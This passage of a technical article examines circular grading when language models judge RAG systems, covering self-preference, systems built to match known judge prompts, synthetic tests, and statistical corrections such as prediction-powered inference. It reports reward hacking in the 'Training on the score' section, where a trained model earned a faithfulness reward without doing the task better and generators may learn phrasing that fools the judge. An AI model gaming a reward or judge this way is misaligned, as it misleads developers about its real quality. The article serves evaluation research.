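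Dietz and colleagues don't regard these scores as real achievements, but they have little human evidence on how much the reports improved. They read two reports on one topic, lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One reader found the citations in the higher-scoring report more trustworthy. Some of the gain in citation support may therefore be real, as it was when search systems reranked with UMBRELA. Early results from TREC 2025 also suggest that scores are inflated. Auto-ARGUE gave the filtered versions of the system almost perfect and nearly identical citation scores, while human assessors on a different track found clear differences between versions.

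The study also compares Crucible with GINGER, a similar system that other researchers designed for a different evaluation. Crucible scored at least 16% higher on every measure, which the study attributes to knowing what the evaluation rewards. This comparison is weaker than the tests with prompts and nuggets, which changed one system at a time, because Crucible and GINGER also differ in other ways.

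It is extreme to assume that a system knows every nugget, but it can predict some of them without a leak. Without access to the human nuggets, Crucible generated one that matched a human nugget about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay a plaintiff. Some sentences it wrote for its own nuggets also covered human ones. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* calls such information a predictable secret, because people withhold it from the system but a model can infer it.

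A good system should anticipate what a reader wants to know, so it is reasonable for it to predict some nuggets. The question about the Arlen Bridge, for example, asks for a date and a designer, so anyone can guess that the answer needs them. But when the list of nuggets is only a sample of what a good report contains, a system that aims at the list can reach full recall while leaving out equally useful facts. If a model wrote the list, a system using the same model may also leave out whatever that model overlooked, and the recall score wouldn't reflect the omission.

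### Nuggets from another model family

Li and colleagues had a natural test of this problem when they evaluated DoGMaTiQ, their system for writing nuggets automatically. Of the 59 entries in the 2025 RAGTIME track, ten used Crucible with a Llama model. The researchers used DoGMaTiQ to write one set of nuggets with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another with Llama 3.3 70B, then scored every entry against each set with Auto-ARGUE.

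Unlike the other entries, the ten Crucible entries scored much higher with the Llama nuggets than their coverage of the human-written nuggets justified. This didn't happen with the Claude nuggets. Kendall's tau with the ranking from human-written nuggets was 0.734 for the Claude nuggets and only 0.319 for the Llama nuggets.

Li and colleagues attribute the protection both to using a different model family and to writing nuggets from documents. But DoGMaTiQ wrote both sets of nuggets from documents, so comparing them mainly supports using a different family. Li and colleagues also expect that Crucible would gain the same advantage under the Claude nuggets if it ran on Claude, so the protection depends on the two models being different rather than on using Claude.

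Circularity may not explain the whole gap in tau. The Llama nuggets were well formed but less specific to the person asking, which could lower agreement for every entry. When people also matched the reports to the nuggets, both sets had an overall tau of 0.505. A version of tau that gives more weight to the leading systems was still higher for the Claude nuggets, at 0.383 against 0.287. The inflated cluster is therefore better evidence of circularity than the drop in correlation.

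### Training on the score

Training with the judge can change what the generator writes, while a filter only removes text it has already written. Each round of training is another chance for the generator to shift toward text that the judge overrates. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Clarke and Dietz quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A generator can raise its faithfulness score in two ways that make its answers worse for the user. It may learn phrasing that leads the judge to accept unsupported claims, in which case the score is wrong. Or it may learn to copy sentences from the passages and leave out anything difficult. For example, "The Arlen Bridge opened in 1931" deserves its faithfulness score of 1 but answers only half the question. A more accurate judge would stop accepting unsupported claims, but it would still give high faithfulness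 scores to cautious, incomplete answers.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that searches, reads the results and reasons about them before answering. The usual reward for such models depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference. The researchers added a small reward when the model's reasoning was faithful to the passages it had just read. A large judge would have been too slow and expensive for training, so they taught a smaller model to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts.

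The table gives averages over seven question-answering datasets:

| Reward during training | Accuracy of answers | Faithfulness of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.431 | 0.608 |
| Correct answers and faithfulness from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 |
| Correct answers first, faithfulness added later | 0.447 | 0.697 |

Rewarding faithfulness from the start produced the highest faithfulness score but almost no gain in accuracy. Adding the reward after the first pass through the training data gave a smaller rise in faithfulness but the best accuracy. Zhou and colleagues describe the early version as reward hacking, meaning the model learned to earn the reward without doing the task better. They suggest that the model stopped exploring other ways of reasoning too soon. Accuracy also fell when they made the faithfulness reward too large.

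The accuracy figures don't depend on the judge, because they come from comparing answers with references. They suggest that a faithfulness reward can help a little if developers introduce it carefully. The faithfulness figures are less reliable, since the small model that supplied the reward also scored the trained systems. The paper describes its evaluation as designed to avoid this circularity. It used a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for systems that other researchers had trained, but the faithfulness scores of its own systems still depend on the model that supplied the reward.

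A human check of the small judge isn't enough either. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples, and the judge's labels matched on 91, but those examples came from a system that had never trained against the judge. A system that has trained against it may produce the kinds of reasoning the judge gets wrong, so the judge's accuracy needs to be tested again on that system's output.

### Tests that a model writes

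A model can also influence the result by writing the test. Developers like synthetic test sets because they can generate thousands of questions from their own documents without waiting for users or experts. Typically, a model reads a passage, then writes a question about it and a reference answer. If the same model then grades the system, it has supplied the question, the reference answer and the grade.

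The model might again mistake 1928, the year work on the Arlen Bridge began, for the year the bridge opened, and record "1928" as the correct answer. A generator that makes the same mistake then gets full marks, while one that correctly answers 1931 fails. The reference answer repeats the model's misreading, so it isn't the independent standard it appears to be.

The questions can be misleading even when every answer is correct. A model that writes a question from a passage may borrow its wording, which makes the passage easier to find than it would be for a real user. It will also tend to ask about facts the passage states clearly. Users may ask vague questions, combine several topics or want something the documents don't contain. High scores on the synthetic questions would then be weak evidence of how well the system handles real ones.

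*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* describes a case in which synthetic tests seem to have worked. The design company Canva wanted to test how well people could find their own private documents, but its developers weren't allowed to look at those documents or the searches. Instead, a language model used anonymised statistics from real use to invent a target document, other documents that resembled it to varying degrees, and searches that a user might write to find the target. Each search was written for a known target, so no judge had to decide what was relevant.

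The search system contained no language model, which ruled out the most direct form of circularity. Canva also used the synthetic tests mainly to reject bad changes early, then tested the promising ones with real users. The synthetic results only had to agree with the later tests on whether a change helped. A RAG developer who uses one model to write the questions, produce the reference answers and grade the responses has neither protection, unless people check the results later.

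## Ways to reduce circular grading and correct its scores

Developers can reduce circular grading by using one model to generate answers and a different one to judge them. They can also have people grade a sample of the same answers, then use those grades to correct the judge's scores. Using a different judge costs less than human grading, but it doesn't show how much error remains.

### A judge from another model family

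To counter self-preference, Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for grading and keeping it out of every system under test. The DoGMaTiQ experiment gives some support for this, because systems built on Llama scored misleadingly well when Llama had written the nuggets but not when Claude had. Benchmark organisers would find the rule hard to enforce because they don't control which models competing teams use.

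A larger or smaller model from the same family doesn't count as a separate model. Every agent and judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) runs on one of two tiers of a single proprietary model family. According to the paper, this setup can't distinguish the flaws of judges in general from the flaws of that family.

Even judges from different companies can make the same mistakes, because they are trained on much of the same text. Suppose each judge wrongly passes 29% of unsupported claims, the rate estimated earlier. If the judges made mistakes independently, a majority vote of three would pass only 20% of these claims, and a majority vote of eleven would pass 7%.

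Suppose that a fifth of the unsupported claims repeat something widely published, and every judge passes them because it learned the same thing in training. If each judge also passes 11% of the other unsupported claims, its overall rate is still 29%. But a vote of three judges now passes 23%, and no panel of any size can get below 20%. Adding judges won't catch the claim that Ingrid Moe designed the railway station if it is in that fifth.

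### Panels that leave out related judges

Dietz and colleagues consider a panel more robust than a single judge reserved for grading. Several models grade each answer and the majority decides, but votes from judges related to the system's own model don't count. This deals with self-preference without banning any model from the systems, but it does not correct errors that all the judges share.

Excluding judges from grading systems built on their own models also means that different panels grade different systems, which matters if some judges are stricter than others. Suppose judges X, Y and Z pass 70%, 80% and 90% of the answers from equally good systems, and the panel averages their scores. A system built on X's model gets 85% from Y and Z, while a system built on Z's model gets 75% from X and Y. The 10-point gap comes entirely from the choice of judges. Using only judges unrelated to either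 system avoids the problem, but in this example that leaves only Y.

### Withheld prompts and nuggets

Keeping the judge's prompts and nuggets secret makes it harder to build a system to match the test. Crucible scored almost perfectly once it had both. But secrecy doesn't help when a system can predict the nuggets or contains a model whose choices resemble the judge's, and it prevents outsiders from checking the evaluation.

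Organizers can solve part of this conflict by publishing prompts after teams have submitted their answers. Upadhyay and colleagues did this in their overview of the 2025 RAG track, which printed several prompts in full. Developers can build later systems around those prompts, so the next test needs new questions and nuggets.

### Crossed tables of generators and judges

A crossed table, in which every judge grades every generator's answers, helps measure self-preference but doesn't remove it. Selvam and Ghosh recommend publishing the full table because all three judges in their experiment were least accurate on Grok's answers. Grok's accuracy on its own answers would have been misleading without the other two judges' results.

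The table compares judges only with one another, so it can't reveal an error they all make. If every judge accepts the railway claim, every score rises and the table looks normal.

### Human-labelled samples

Human labels can reveal errors that every model makes, but they are useful only if the annotators work independently of the judge. The two annotators for *ragR* followed the same written instructions and could not see the judge's verdicts or each other's labels. They also could not search the web, use AI tools or rely on their own knowledge of the subject. Such knowledge can mislead people as well as models when they judge faithfulness.

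A sample labelled by people makes it possible to estimate the judge's errors and correct the average score. It doesn't remove the judge's errors on the remaining answers, and people make mistakes too, as the disagreements at TREC showed.

### How unequal leniency creates a false gap

Suppose systems A and B each answer 80% of questions correctly. The judge is the model that powers A. It passes 95% of correct answers from both systems, but it passes 40% of A's incorrect answers and only 20% of B's.

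| Share of all answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers that the judge passes | 95% of 80% = 76% | 95% of 80% = 76% |
| Bad answers that the judge passes | 40% of 20% = 8% | 20% of 20% = 4% |
| Score the judge reports | 84% | 80% |

The judge gives A a 4-point lead that doesn't exist. Its score for B is exactly right only because the 4 points lost by rejecting good answers happen to equal the 4 points gained by passing bad ones. If B were really right 60% of the time, the judge would give it a score of 65%.

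In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that this pattern is general. An imperfect judge overrates systems whose true accuracy is below a certain level and underrates those above it. That level depends on the judge's two error rates.

They correct the score with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

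*Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 0.95 for both systems. *Specificity* is the share of bad answers that it rejects, which is 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B. The corrected scores are

- System A: (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 ÷ 0.55 = 0.80
- System B: (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.80

The false gap disappears. The judge is just as lenient toward its own model as before, but the formula takes that leniency into account.

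### Why each generator needs its own error rates

Developers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels, and applying the rates from one labeled set of answers to every system can distort the comparison. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of bad answers from A and B and finds a specificity of 0.70. The formula then gives A 0.54 ÷ 0.65, or 83%, and B 0.50 ÷ 0.65, or 77%, so the correction increases the false gap from 4 points to 6.

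*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem with real models. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points when Mistral Large was the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology | Mathematics |
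|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |

In biology, the raw scores put the wrong model ahead. The shared correction made the error much worse, and the result still appeared statistically certain. Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

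The cause is the denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. In biology it was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies any error in the estimated rates. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values.

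Shared rates can mislead even when the difference in J is small. In mathematics, the difference was statistically compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still showed Qwen clearly ahead when the models were nearly tied.

### Small samples and wide margins

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. With only 70 similar pairs, the true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 0.77 and 0.93. The study applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, and it lists as a limitation its assumption that the rates stay constant.

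Specificity is often harder to estimate in RAG evaluation because good systems produce few bad answers. Suppose people label 100 of system A's answers and find 20 bad ones, of which the judge rejected 12. The estimated specificity is 0.60, but the true value could plausibly be from 0.39 to 0.78. If the judge has also graded 1,000 other answers, the corrected score is 80%, with a margin of about 11 points either way. The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of only 8 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

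Lee, Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches using human preferences from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' responses. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected score to beat the same number of human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier test for the judge. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges on Chatbot Arena, so current models may be accurate enough there too.

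### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference usually gets more from the same labels. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's average is from the human average and adjusts by that amount:

estimate = judge's average over many unlabelled answers + average of (human score − judge's score) over the labelled answers

Suppose the judge passes 84% of A's unlabelled answers. In a random sample of 100 others, people approve 82 and the judge passes 86, an average difference of −4 points. The corrected estimate is 84 − 4, or 80%. The same formula works for scores between 0 and 1, such as faithfulness. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method remains valid even with a poor judge, though such a judge does little to narrow the margin of error.

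A refined version, called PPI++, reduces the judge's influence when its scores don't track the human ones closely. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than the sensitivity and specificity correction. Their formulas give these approximate 95% margins for the two systems, each with 100 labelled answers and 1,000 others that only the judge has graded:

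| Method | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±7.8 points | ±7.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±11.2 | ±7.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.1 | ±6.1 |
| PPI++ | ±6.4 | ±5.5 |

The gain is smaller for A because the judge's leniency toward A's bad answers makes its verdicts less informative. With this many labels, even PPI++ couldn't reliably detect a real 4-point gap between the systems.

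The labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers that the score describes. Suppose a developer uses old labels from a version of B that was right only half the time. The judge would have passed 57.5% of those answers, so the average difference is −7.5 points. Adding that difference to the current system's score gives 72.5% instead of 80%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 80%, provided the judge's error rates hadn't changed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer this correction for that reason. With fresh random labels from each system, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice.

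Neither method can get information from a judge that the system has already used as a filter. In the earlier filtering example, the judge approved all of system B's remaining claims, although the passages supported only 81%. Its sensitivity on those claims is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the first formula divides zero by zero. Prediction-powered inference gives 100% − 19%, or 81%, which is the same estimate the human labels give without the judge.

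### ARES

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, applied prediction-powered inference to RAG soon after its introduction. Their system works in three stages:

1. A language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, reads passages from the developer's documents and writes questions with good and bad answers.
2. These examples train three small classifiers, which judge context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevancy.
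3. The classifiers grade a sample of each RAG system's output. Prediction-powered inference then uses at least 150 human-labelled examples to correct the averages and attach confidence intervals.

Training separate classifiers reduces the risk of self-preference, but they can still learn FLAN-T5's mistakes from the synthetic examples. The human labels provide the independent check. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried replacing them with GPT-4 labels, which worked less well.

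The main test of ARES used nine mock systems for each of six datasets, with known success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. ARES ranked the systems more accurately than Ragas did, with a Kendall's tau 0.065 higher on context relevance and 0.132 higher on answer relevancy. It also ranked them more accurately than 150 human labels per system did, while using 78% fewer labels (300 for all nine systems, compared with 1,350).

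Sharing labels in this way assumes that the judge's average error is the same for every system. It also means that plain prediction-powered inference adds the same amount to every score, so it can't change the ranking. The reported improvement from adding it was small, a net gain of at most one correctly ordered pair out of 36 in each test, and may have had another cause.

The results on real systems are more persuasive. ARES ranked ten combinations of retrievers and generators with an average tau of 0.91 for context relevance and 0.97 for answer relevancy. Its intervals contained the true score more than 95% of the time.

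The evidence on faithfulness is weaker. On two datasets where humans had labeled whether a source supports an answer, ARES estimated that 47.8% and 83.5% of answers were supported, while the true rates were 45.8% and 85.9%. Its classifier correctly classified only 62.5% of the individual answers in the first dataset. Each estimate also used 200 human labels, and those labels alone would typically have given an estimate about as close to the true rate.

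ARES didn't transfer well to very different material. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained the classifiers on English questions about Wikipedia, tau fell to 0.33 on other languages and 0.28 on computer code.

### Later evidence on gains and failures

The original claim for PPI++ was that it always does at least as well as human labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only with many labels, because the method has to use the same small sample to work out how much to trust the judge. For normally distributed scores and a very large unlabelled set, PPI++ helps only if

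correlation between judge and human scores > 1 ÷ √(number of labels − 2)

The threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 50. Most useful judges should exceed it, but a weak judge with few labels can make the estimate worse. Using the same labels to set the judge's influence and to calculate the score can also make the confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the labels between the two steps avoids this, though it raises the threshold.

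Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, set a higher standard for a useful judge. In simulations, a squared correlation of 0.4 between the judge's scores and human labels made each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels, and 0.6 made it as informative as about 2.3. Below 0.2, the gain was negligible. The ARES classifier that was right 62.5% of the time probably had a squared correlation of only about 0.06, so its gain would be negligible too.

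Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen labels for each system, and separate labels for tuning the judge. If a developer adjusts the prompt to fix mistakes on the labelled sample, the judge will look more accurate on that sample than it is on other data, and the correction will be too small. ARES does not follow the second recommendation, because it uses the same human labels to decide when to stop training the classifiers and to correct their scores.

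A judge that agrees closely with people can still need correction. In one simulated example, Arawjo compared two versions of a system that gives feedback on job interviews. The version with shorter responses was actually 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but the judge favored longer responses and scored it 0.08 points lower. The judge's agreement with human scores was 0.83, which many researchers would accept as proof of reliability. With 15 labels per version, prediction-powered inference estimated that the version with shorter responses was 1.43 points better (95% interval 0.53 to 2.32).

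On simulated rating scales, uncorrected scores produced the most false differences when agreement was about 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias can look statistically significant.

Correction can't always fix a poor judge's scores. In Fiedler's biology test with Mistral Large, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true value of 4.8. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the best result.

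### What a report should state

Readers can't judge how circular an evaluation is, or check its correction, without these details:

- *Models:* the exact versions and settings of the judge and the generator, and whether they belong to the same family.
- *Prompts:* the full text of the judge's prompts, including any that split answers into claims, and the rules for scoring refusals and unsupported claims.
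- *Judges inside the system:* any use of the judge or a related model to rerank passages, filter drafts, train the generator or write the test.
- *Human agreement:* how closely the judge matches people at the level where developers will use the score. Dietz and colleagues cite a study of dialogue metrics in which the ranking of systems matched people's perfectly, while agreement on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61.
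- *Correction:* the raw and corrected scores with confidence intervals, the method, the number of labels for each generator, and how the developers chose the labelled answers. For pass-or-fail judges, Fiedler also asks for sensitivity and specificity.

A report should also state who supplied the "human" labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* states that experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases, and that a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Its agreement figures for that test therefore mostly measure agreement between models.
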